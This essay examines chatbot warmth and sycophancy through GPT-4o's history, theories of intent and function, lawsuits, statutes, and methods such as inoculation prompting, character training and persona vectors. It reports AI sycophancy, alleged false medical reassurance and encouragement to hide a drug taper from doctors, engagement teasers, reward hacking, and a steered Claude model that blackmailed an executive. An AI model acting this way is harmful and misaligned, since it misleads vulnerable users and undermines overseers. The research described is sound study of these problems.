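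OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It described the new model as "less effusively agreeable", with fewer unnecessary emojis, so the reduction in flattery was intended. Users complained that the model was also colder. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) describes people who had grown used to GPT-4o's tone and thought GPT-5 couldn't reproduce it. Within a day of the launch, Altman said Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o.

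One user wrote to Altman on Reddit that the bonds people had formed with GPT-4o were "a measure of success", and that the upgrade had "killed off" a friend. Another, whose comment Willison highlighted, relied on GPT-4o for "emotional nuance" and creative work. These comments show that some people valued GPT-4o's manner very much, but not how common the feeling was, because contented or indifferent users had little reason to post.

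GPT-5's launch had other problems besides its tone. OpenAI had removed the older models without warning, and the part of ChatGPT that decides which version of GPT-5 answers a question had broken for much of launch day. In a post that Willison reproduced on 8 August, Altman said the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Someone disappointed by GPT-5 that day could have been reacting to its manner, a weaker answer or the loss of a familiar product. But the complaints about coldness continued after the repair, and OpenAI took them seriously.

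Altman soon announced a personality that would feel warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", in a post quoted in Beebom's *OpenAI to Improve ChatGPT 5’s Personality After User Backlash*. OpenAI made the change on 15 August. The company told users to expect touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", which it said were not flattery (Dataconomy, 2025). Turley told journalists that the first version of GPT-5 had been "just very to the point".

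This warmth is an unusually clear case of deliberate design, because OpenAI said what it was adding, when and why. The original coldness is harder to classify. OpenAI had aimed for less agreement and fewer emojis, but a week later it treated the resulting formality as a fault, so the formality was probably a by-product of efforts to reduce flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues found that making models warmer also made them more sycophantic, and perhaps warmth and sycophancy also tend to decrease together. OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-5's training to confirm that.

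OpenAI's distinction between warmth and flattery also depends on the conversation. If a model opens with "Good question" whatever the user asks, the praise will sometimes be false.

Restoring GPT-4o was a more deliberate choice than releasing it had been. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes Altman's remark that OpenAI had been tracking people's attachment to particular models "for the past year or so". The company therefore knew about the attachment and the sycophancy when it brought the model back. Months later, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o partly because users preferred its "conversational style and warmth" and partly because they needed time to move creative work to other models. OpenAI had partly designed that warmth and users had partly selected it, and the company now kept it because customers asked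 for it.

### Growth and user signals again

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" inside the company. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described severe competitive pressure and said the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman had said that month that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health problems and could relax some restrictions, and customers could choose a "friendly" personality.

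In December, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Schechner and colleagues. They say these signals include one-click feedback, the kind of data that had contributed to the trouble in April. Some employees had warned before then that relying too heavily on such data could make a model unsafe. One person who worked on GPT-4o called the resulting increase in daily users a "wow" bump.

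OpenAI told the reporters that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced feedback with expert review to improve warmth "without it becoming overly agreeable". The memo shows that OpenAI returned to the method knowing the risk, but it doesn't show that later models became more sycophantic as a result. The method can also reward clear and useful answers, and outsiders don't know the weights before or after the adjustment. The increase in daily users is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4o gained abilities and features over the same period.

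OpenAI also went on adjusting the tone directly, as its release notes record.

| Date | Model | Change OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better recognition of distress, with supportive and grounding language |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | A new system prompt to make it more conversational and adapt its tone to context |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more measured and grounded tone |
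| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |

The January change is the easiest to trace because OpenAI made it by rewriting ChatGPT's instructions. The March change suggests that unwanted behaviors kept appearing. Teasers invite the user to send another message, so selecting for longer conversations could have encouraged them, but the model might also have learned them from advertising on the web. OpenAI's decision to remove the teasers doesn't show which happened.

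### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models now had the improvements users had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, people briefed on the decision gave a reason that the announcement left out, saying that OpenAI officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. By then a California judge had agreed to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths and mental breakdowns among ChatGPT users.

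The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people liked GPT-4o, because only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 paid that much, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. The number of people this represents is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) calculated about 100,000 from an estimated 100 million daily users, while the Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands.

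Those who objected were more visible than their share of users would suggest. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and some said the model had helped them through suicidal periods. A Syracuse University researcher analyzed posts from #Keep4o, a campaign to save the model, and found that about 27% showed clear emotional attachment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Most of the posts did not clearly express attachment, although someone who wrote about losing a useful writing tool might also have been fond of it.

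OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available to outside developers through its API, and business customers could use it in their own custom chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI also kept part of GPT-4o's manner in later models. It says that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personalities and the controls for warmth. Users' choices had helped to select that warmth in GPT-4o, and OpenAI then made warmth a stated aim for its replacements.

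## What emergence implies about developers' intent

OpenAI described GPT-4o's flattery as an unintended side effect. Someone defending developers could turn this into a general argument:

1. The chatbot's comforting behaviour emerged from training.
2. Nobody intends what emerges from training.
3. Developers answer only for what they intend.

If all of this were true, developers would not be responsible when a chatbot promises a failing student that everything will be fine, or when it does something worse. A related idea already appears in legal debate. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says that comments from AI developers suggest the usual tests for defective design may not fit LLMs, because nobody can trace a particular reply to specific programming.

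### Whether emergent behaviour is unintended

The argument works only if "emerged" means the same thing in its first two claims. If the word means only that the model learned the behaviour, developers could still have intended it, as Anthropic did with Claude's warmth.

If "emerged" means that the behaviour is a by-product, it is much more plausible that nobody intended it. But it is difficult to show that a chatbot's comforting behaviour is a by-product. GPT-4o's was not entirely one, because OpenAI had staff who worked on its tone and trained it on users' choices.

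Whether an ability emerges at scale has no bearing on whether developers intended it. A company might build a larger model hoping it will handle feelings better, and if it does, the ability is both emergent and intended.

The argument that developers didn't intend an emergent behaviour is strongest when "emergent" means that they didn't predict it, since people rarely intend what they haven't thought of. This defence no longer applies once developers know about the behaviour. After users posted screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery, for example, OpenAI could predict that similar training might produce more of it.

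### Aiming, foreseeing, ignoring and failing to look

People are also responsible for many things they don't intend. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message didn't mean to, but is still responsible. Responsibility depends on whether the driver, or the developer, intended the effect, foresaw it, or should have foreseen it.

Suppose a chatbot's false comfort leads a student to skip an exam retake. The developer aimed at this effect if it was part of their reason for building the chatbot that way, and they would have counted its absence as a failure. The developer only foresaw the effect if they expected it but would have been just as happy without it. Jeremy Bentham called such effects obliquely intentional. A developer who consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the effect was reckless, as defined by the Model Penal Code, an influential template for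 American criminal law. A developer who never looked for the effect, when a careful one would have, was negligent.

A company can intend one effect of a reply, foresee another, and overlook a third. For example, it can want replies to open kindly, foresee that some readers will find this cloying, and never consider how it affects someone with delusions. Proving that the company wanted its model to sound warm therefore doesn't prove that it wanted users to become dependent on the model.

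| Case | Aimed at | Foreseen | Known risk ignored | Failure to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted sympathetic line | The line, yes | Yes, by reading the rule | If the author knew where it misfired | For unusual inputs |
| A by-product of pretraining | No | Often, by anyone who knows the corpus | If tests or users had revealed a problem | If nobody tested it before release |
| A behaviour selected by ratings | Approval was the aim | Increasingly, as research appeared | If staff had raised the alarm | If nobody tested for flattery |
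| A behaviour kept after warnings | Keeping it, yes; harm, usually no | Yes | Yes, unless the risk was justified | No |

Weizenbaum intended ELIZA to say "I am sorry to hear you are unhappy". He presumably didn't intend it to console someone who was unhappy about being caught stealing, but he could have predicted from the rule behind that reply that it might.

A base model can offer condolences without any developer intending it to, though a developer can easily foresee this if the training data includes bereavement threads. Failing to foresee odder by-products, such as Claude's remark about "our ancestors", is more excusable. In either case, the developer can test how the model answers people in distress before releasing it.

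When ratings select a behaviour, the developer aims for approval and training produces the behaviour that earns it. A developer might not have expected flattery in 2021, but by 2025 it was much harder to be surprised by it, because researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had published work on sycophancy and OpenAI had written a rule against it. OpenAI said it had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the April update, which suggests it failed to look for the problem. Its employees said the team responsible for tone had already objected, which is closer to ignoring a known risk. Whether the company knew of the risk depends partly on whose knowledge counts as the company's, since the person who notices a fault may not be the one who approves the launch. Courts often attribute what employees learn at work to their employer, but the rules vary.

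The origin of a behaviour matters much less once a developer has been warned about it and keeps it. When OpenAI restored the late-March version of GPT-4o, it tolerated flattery but did not aim for it. Whether such a choice is reckless depends on how serious the known danger was and how much the developer would have had to give up for a safer option.

### Behaviour that is there because it works

A behaviour can also be present because of its effect even if nobody planned it. Philosophers have studied this possibility mostly through biological organs. In his 1973 paper "Functions", Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so only pumping is their function.

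Wright's definition applies quite well to RLHF. In the earlier example, training made validating openings common because annotators preferred them, so winning approval is one function of these openings. Comforting users is also a function only if it helps explain why annotators approved, as it would if they imagined an upset person feeling better. If they stopped reading after a kind first line, any comfort that users get is more like a side effect, as the heart's noise is a side effect of pumping blood.

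Christopher Boorse objected that Wright's definition is too broad. Suppose a leaking hose releases gas that knocks out anyone who comes to mend it. The leak persists because of this effect, but it is strange to call the effect its function. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) excludes the leak by requiring a history of copying. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things and exists because they had a certain effect. RLHF has something like this history, because later replies resemble earlier ones that scored well.

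Millikan also applied her theory to language. On that theory, "I'm so sorry" has a consoling function even when ELIZA prints it, because people keep saying it partly to console others. By contrast, pretraining strengthened a base model's tendency to use the phrase because doing so improved prediction, and it would have strengthened a tendency to use an insult for the same reason.

Artefacts are harder to classify than organs because their makers have intentions. Beth Preston argues that these intentions don't settle what an artefact is for. She distinguishes between functions that come from a history of reproduction and functions that depend on what a thing currently does in a larger system. For example, manufacturers now make many pipe cleaners for children's crafts, whatever the inventor had in mind. Similarly, a company could build a general assistant and keep its warm manner in later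 versions because lonely users return to it.

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas give intentions a larger role in *Technical Functions* (2010). In their theory, an artefact has a function relative to a use plan, a series of actions for reaching a goal with it. Designers usually develop and communicate the plan, though users can also devise one. If annotators selected for validation without noticing, it would have no technical function at first. It could gain one if the company advertised a "friendly" setting, or if users recommended the chatbot to each other for bad days.

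A developer can correctly object that all of this concerns function, not intent. Natural selection gave hearts a function without intending to. This limits what critics can infer. If models often validate users because annotators liked validation, the behavior is no accident, but that doesn't show that anyone at the company wanted users to depend on it.

Natural selection has no one supervising it, but RLHF does, so dog breeding is a closer comparison. A breeder who selects for flat faces may get puppies that struggle to breathe. The breathing trouble has no function, because no one chose the parents for it, and at first the breeder may not have foreseen it. A breeder who hears the puppies wheeze and breeds from the same line again can no longer say the problem was unforeseen. The same applies to a developer who learns what a reward signal has been selecting and keeps using it.

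### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be no one whom others can fairly hold responsible, a problem he called the responsibility gap. In his view, people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. A conventional programmer writes the rules and can check them, but the maker of a learning machine gives up some of this control and may be unable, even in principle, to predict its behaviour. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility could not deal with them.

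Matthias was especially concerned with machines that keep learning after deployment. A chatbot's parameters usually stay fixed between updates, so developers can test the same network that users will get. They can't test every conversation, and a chatbot with a memory may respond differently after a user has confided in it for six months, but this gap is smaller than the one Matthias described.

Critics of the idea point out that people choose the training objective, which tests to run and whether to release the model. OpenAI chose to reward thumbs-up ratings and decided that good trial results outweighed the testers' doubts. Engineers can't know what a chatbot will say in a particular conversation, and these decisions didn't require them to, but they can know that a model trained on approval will probably tell some people what they want to hear.

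The responsibility gap may be real when a behaviour first appears. A developer could hardly have anticipated emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues published their work on insecure code, though others could test for it afterwards. A different problem arises when no one sees the whole process. An annotator likes a kind sentence, an engineer sets the strength of training and a manager reads the trial results, and each may do a reasonable job. In this case, people could have prevented the harm, but blame is hard to divide among them.

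Blaming someone and making them pay are separate matters. Parents may pay for a window their child broke even if no one blames them. California has taken a similar view of AI. Since January 2026, its Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the harm or that it was unforeseeable.

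### Design defects

A designer's intent mostly doesn't matter under American product liability law. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of that law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. California courts use two tests from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Plaintiffs can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

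Negligence claims ask whether the maker took reasonable care. The judge Learned Hand reduced this to a formula in 1947, under which a precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test for sycophancy costs $1 million and would lower the chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million, so the company should run the test. Nothing in the formula represents the company's wishes. But judges assess P by what the company could have known, so a truly unpredictable behaviour still helps the defence.

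Plaintiffs can show that an alternative design existed without tracing a reply to particular parameters. They can propose giving users' ratings less weight, using another launch test, changing the system prompt or returning to an older model. OpenAI changed the system prompt and returned to an older model in April 2025. California courts let plaintiffs cite such later repairs in strict-liability cases, where the maker can be liable without being careless, but not to prove negligence.

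It is harder to prove that the alternative would have prevented a particular injury. Experts could give two versions of a model the same conversation and sample a hundred replies from each. If one gave dangerous reassurance 30 times and the other 3, that would be strong evidence that the first was riskier. But it wouldn't show what would have happened to one person over several months, because different replies would have led that person to write different messages.

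It is also hard to separate a chatbot's design from its content. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". An endless feed is the same feature whatever appears in it, but a chatbot's false promise is itself content, so plaintiffs have to argue that the tendency to make such promises is a design feature. The evidence that ratings can select for endorsement supports that argument.

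OpenAI denies that product liability law applies to ChatGPT. In California filings, it calls ChatGPT a "software based service", the National Law Review article reports, and product liability traditionally covers products, not services. In October 2026, in suits over a mass shooting, the company told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The victims' families amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

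### Garcia, Raine and Wan

The allegations in these three lawsuits are unproven. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character encouraged him to end his life, and that the companies were strictly liable for harm from foreseeable use by minors. *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, from Moody's, lists the lack of age checks and reporting tools among the alleged design defects. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service and its messages were speech protected by the First Amendment.

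In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether she treated the chatbot as a product. The National Law Review article and Moody's report that she did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because she accepted the label for claims about the app's features but not for the ideas its characters expressed, and because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true. She also declined to hold, at that point, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

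The parties then agreed to settle, so no jury considered whether the design was defective. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January, allowing 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their claims include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to Digitalic, an Italian technology magazine, they allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into about a week before it launched GPT-4o. They also allege that the company replaced a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction never to end the conversation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports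 that they also allege OpenAI used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI denies liability. It says that ChatGPT directed Adam towards help more than a hundred times and that he got around its safeguards by presenting his questions as material for fiction or research. In its formal answer, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

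Much could depend on how precisely a developer must foresee a harm before it no longer counts as "unforeseeable". OpenAI raised emotional reliance as a risk in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o. That suggests it foresaw attachment in general, but not that it foresaw a teenager spending months discussing suicide with its chatbot. The Raines will presumably argue for the broader description of the harm and OpenAI for the narrower one.

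In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined Raine with 11 other cases against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. It did not rule on ChatGPT's design. OpenAI supported the coordination, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The lawyers who requested it allege that OpenAI gave ChatGPT mannerisms "calibrated to convey human-like empathy" and increased its sycophancy to affirm users' emotions. The same document lists ChatGPT's "lack of empathy" among its dangers. Both allegations can be true if the chatbot produces empathic language without recognising that a user is in danger, but they suggest different remedies, since making ChatGPT colder would address only the first.

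The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from a seizure drug over about 25 days, encouraged her to hide this from her doctors and explained away her symptoms. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* lists the claims as negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence.

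Reassurance is central to this case. The New York Times found in the chat logs that Wan had expressed concern about the withdrawal at least 158 times. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* reports that ChatGPT allegedly told her "absolutely not to worry". The day before she is thought to have died, it allegedly said that a headache wasn't dangerous and was part of her brain's recovery. A reply that acknowledged her fear without making any claim about her health could have been just as kind.

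Her parents base their argument for a safer design on OpenAI's Model Spec. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the Spec firmly prohibits reproducing copyrighted text but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. The parents contend that OpenAI could have prohibited advice on prescriptions just as firmly. Like the Raines' comparison, this is good evidence that OpenAI could set strict priorities. It is weaker evidence that a strict rule would work, since recognising copied text is easier than recognising dangerous advice across thousands of messages. A complete ban would also have drawbacks under California's risk-benefit test, because many people ask chatbots harmless questions about their medicines.

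OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said the case involved an older model, since withdrawn, and that newer models better recognise when someone needs urgent attention. When these reports appeared, the company had not yet answered in court and no judge had ruled on the claims.

### Where purpose and knowledge still matter

Some legal claims depend on what a company knew or wanted. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let one suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a related case in state court. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned in part that liability for failing to warn depends on the specific risks the defendants knew about. Those risks may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The ruling was procedural, but it means a company's knowledge of one danger may not count as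 knowledge of another.

Intent matters more where plaintiffs rely on criminal statutes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts four suits that allege a violation of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A developer could answer such a claim by showing that the encouragement was an unintended by-product, even if the same evidence would not defeat a design-defect claim.

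State governments have also alleged deliberate design. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and build dependency. Oregon sued in November for at least $2 billion, alleging that OpenAI "deliberately engineered ChatGPT with features designed to hook users" (Freedom Bunker, *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats*, 2026). The state also quotes Altman as saying that people rely on ChatGPT too much and that this "feels really bad to me".

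Altman's remark is evidence that he knew about the reliance, but a person who regrets an effect was probably not aiming at it. Sycophancy alone doesn't prove the states' claim either, because training on ratings can produce it even if nobody planned to make users dependent. Internal records of why OpenAI chose a reward signal or kept a model would be better evidence of intent. Oregon may not need such records for all its claims. It seeks penalties for wilful violations of its trade practices law, which counts a violation as wilful if the company should have known it was breaking the law.

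### Statutes that cover effects

The European Union's AI Act also mixes intent and effect. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain AI systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so a company can break the rule without intending the distortion. But the rule covers only systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so ordinary sympathy falls well outside the rule.

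The word "purposefully" seems to make intention relevant again. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, however, a system can be covered if it learned manipulative techniques from its data, or by gaming human feedback, even if its provider never intended this. The Commission thus largely rejects the argument, which a developer might make, that a model trained on ratings has no purposes. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's courts can settle what the word means.

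California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines companion chatbots by what they can do. It covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Legislators removed a provision in an early draft that would have required operators to take steps against chatbots encouraging greater engagement, so the law doesn't directly restrict the kind of selection that made GPT-4o flattering.

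New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship. If a general assistant became affectionate through users' ratings, its developer could argue that it never designed the assistant to simulate a relationship. That argument would not help under California's definition, which covers a chatbot that can meet someone's social needs, however it gained that ability.

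## Predicting and controlling supportive behaviour

Laws that cover a chatbot's effects assume that its developer can find and change those effects. A developer can change the text a model learns from, the replies that training rewards, the character it trains the model to have, the model's internal activity or the instructions that precede a conversation. It can also test the model and refuse to release it. Which of these methods will work depends partly on where the behaviour came from. For example, filtering the pretraining data does little to change behaviour caused by a business's own system prompt.

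### Changing the pretraining data

If a supportive habit is a by-product of pretraining, the obvious way to change it is to change the corpus. This has worked for other traits. In a 2026 study cited by Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues increased the share of pretraining text describing AI systems that behave well or badly, and the finished assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse. Descriptions may even be enough without examples. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never shown it Pangolin doing so.

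Neither experiment involved comforting anyone. Anthropic has proposed, as future work, adding examples of healthy emotional regulation to pretraining data, including "composed empathy" and warmth that keeps appropriate boundaries. The persona in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* barely showed until fine-tuning, which is some reason for caution. Pretraining is also the most expensive stage to repeat, so developers are limited in how many versions they can try. Marks and colleagues mention the cheaper option of training on stories about admirable AI systems in a separate stage after the main pretraining, which Anthropic has already done for other traits.

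A fair test of how stories shape the way a model comforts people would train two copies of the model on the same number of stories in which an AI consoles someone. The AI would admit what it doesn't know in one set and promise that all will be well in the other. If both copies then had identical post-training, any difference in false reassurance would come from the stories.

### Changing what training rewards

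When ratings have selected a behaviour, the developer can correct the comparisons, as Movva and colleagues did for toxic replies, or give users' ratings less weight. Either adjustment has to be precise. In the earlier example of validating openings, at β = 0.1, a 52% preference for them led to a share of 49% and a 55% preference to a share of 76%, so a developer who misjudged annotators' preferences by three points would get a noticeably different chatbot.

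Sometimes the same replies contain both wanted and unwanted behaviour, so the developer can't discard one without the other. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) left such replies in the training data, changed the prompts to request the unwanted behaviour, and removed the request when they tested the model. Anthropic used the same idea in its experiment with requests to cheat, in which Claude learned to cheat but did not become malicious.

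In one test, they trained Gemma 2B, a small Google assistant, on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a solution and the model praised the user, agreed and worked through the answer. The user was always right in the training data, so the model learned to agree even with wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this sycophancy on both these problems and other tasks. Most instructions of this kind slightly reduced accuracy on the original problems.

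Most instructions to praise the user, by contrast, left sycophancy unchanged or increased it, but they did reduce how much the model praised people. Every training reply had contained both praise and agreement, yet Wichers and colleagues could reduce one without the other. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a chatbot to stop making false promises while remaining sympathetic.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest why the method works. To use invented figures, suppose a model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 1%, so the training penalty, −ln p, is 4.6. If the prompt already says "You always speak in Spanish", the probability might be 90% and the penalty only 0.1. Training then has little left to correct, so it does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. In their experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on replies that were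 all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included that instruction, the model later wrote in English but still often used capitals.

The method is sensitive to wording. When Wichers and colleagues replaced "Behave as if" with "Respond as if", the prompt became much less effective. They could partly predict which prompts would work by measuring how strongly each one produced the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth used a base model that didn't follow the instructions at all. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found a similar problem with assistants. Its prompts often failed to produce the harmful trait, perhaps because the models refused. Tan and colleagues add that other system prompts can still bring out a trait after inoculation, so the method makes the trait less common by default without removing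 it.

### Training a character

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their full methods for character training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a complete method that anyone can run. They applied it to three small assistants, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, using 11 characters. One, "loving", validates feelings and offers kind, hopeful support.

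For each character, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model answered a set of prompts while following these statements, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to favour the larger model's replies over its own. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on both.

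They measured the result by asking each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which. Another LLM read the reply and judged which trait the model had chosen. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44, and Gemma's top trait under one version of the instructions was "anxious", which fits its distress over unsolvable puzzles. After training on the loving character, the correlation was 0.87, even though the models came from three companies. This suggests that a developer can override much of a model's earlier manner.

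The trained characters were also fairly durable. The researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally, then used a classifier to identify the character from the reply. Characters set only by a system prompt often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant. On average, trained characters lasted better than those produced by prompting or steering.

Maiya and colleagues report little or no effect on general ability, except from a deliberately malicious character. Their results for Qwen on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, look less reassuring.

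| Model | TruthfulQA, original | After "loving" | After "flourishing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 45.4 | 42.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.4 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 46.6 | 44.5 |

Qwen lost 7.3 points on this test after training on the loving character, with standard errors of just over one point. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also made more mistakes on it. But Qwen lost nearly as much with "flourishing", a character whose statements tell it to speak hard truths, so tenderness is probably not the cause. Qwen's score on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. Nobody tested whether the loving models gave false reassurance, which "hopeful support" could easily encourage.

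### Persona vectors

Researchers steer a model's traits using directions called persona vectors. Chen and colleagues (2025) found a way to extract a persona vector from a short written description of the trait. Lambert explains the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

For sycophancy, an LLM turns a description such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" into pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The model under study answers under both. Researchers record its activations at a chosen layer, average them over each reply, and compute

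v = (average activation in replies with the trait) − (average activation in replies without it)

Anything the two sets of replies have in common, such as the subjects they discuss, cancels out. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to its activation h each time it produces a token:

h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. With the sycophancy vector, replies go from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery as α grows. Lambert also describes work by Feng and colleagues, who extracted ten vectors for personality traits, including compassion. For nine of the ten, measured personality changed almost linearly with α (R² above 0.94), so researchers could predict quite well how much effect a given α would have.

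This pattern has limits. When Anthropic steered an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its "anger" vector, moderate steering increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair to blackmail him.

Strong steering also makes models less capable. Maiya and colleagues cite work by Chen's team and another group, which found that scores on general tests fall as steering gets stronger. In their own comparison, an LLM judge found character-trained replies more coherent than steered ones in 78% of cases for Llama, 94% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma. One steered reply, meant to be sarcastic, turned into long strings of hyphenated words. Steering therefore seems better suited to small corrections than to building a warm product.

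Persona vectors can also forecast behaviour. The model's activation at the last token of the prompt, measured along v, predicts how strongly the coming reply will show the trait, so a developer could flag a conversation before the model has answered. Training data can be screened in a similar way. For each example, researchers compare the activation for the training reply with the activation for the reply the model would have given anyway:

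projection difference = (a_training − a_own) · v / |v|

Suppose a training reply measures 3 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own reply to the same prompt measures 1. The difference of 2 suggests that training on this example would make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own reply also measured 3, training on the example would change it little. According to Lambert, this screening catches examples that an LLM would miss when reading the text. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm rewrites would be a good test, because they looked accurate but training on them still made models agree with more mistakes.

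Chen's team also added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. The vector supplies the trait, so the model doesn't need to change in that direction to fit the data. This is much like an inoculation prompt, but it acts on activations instead of words.

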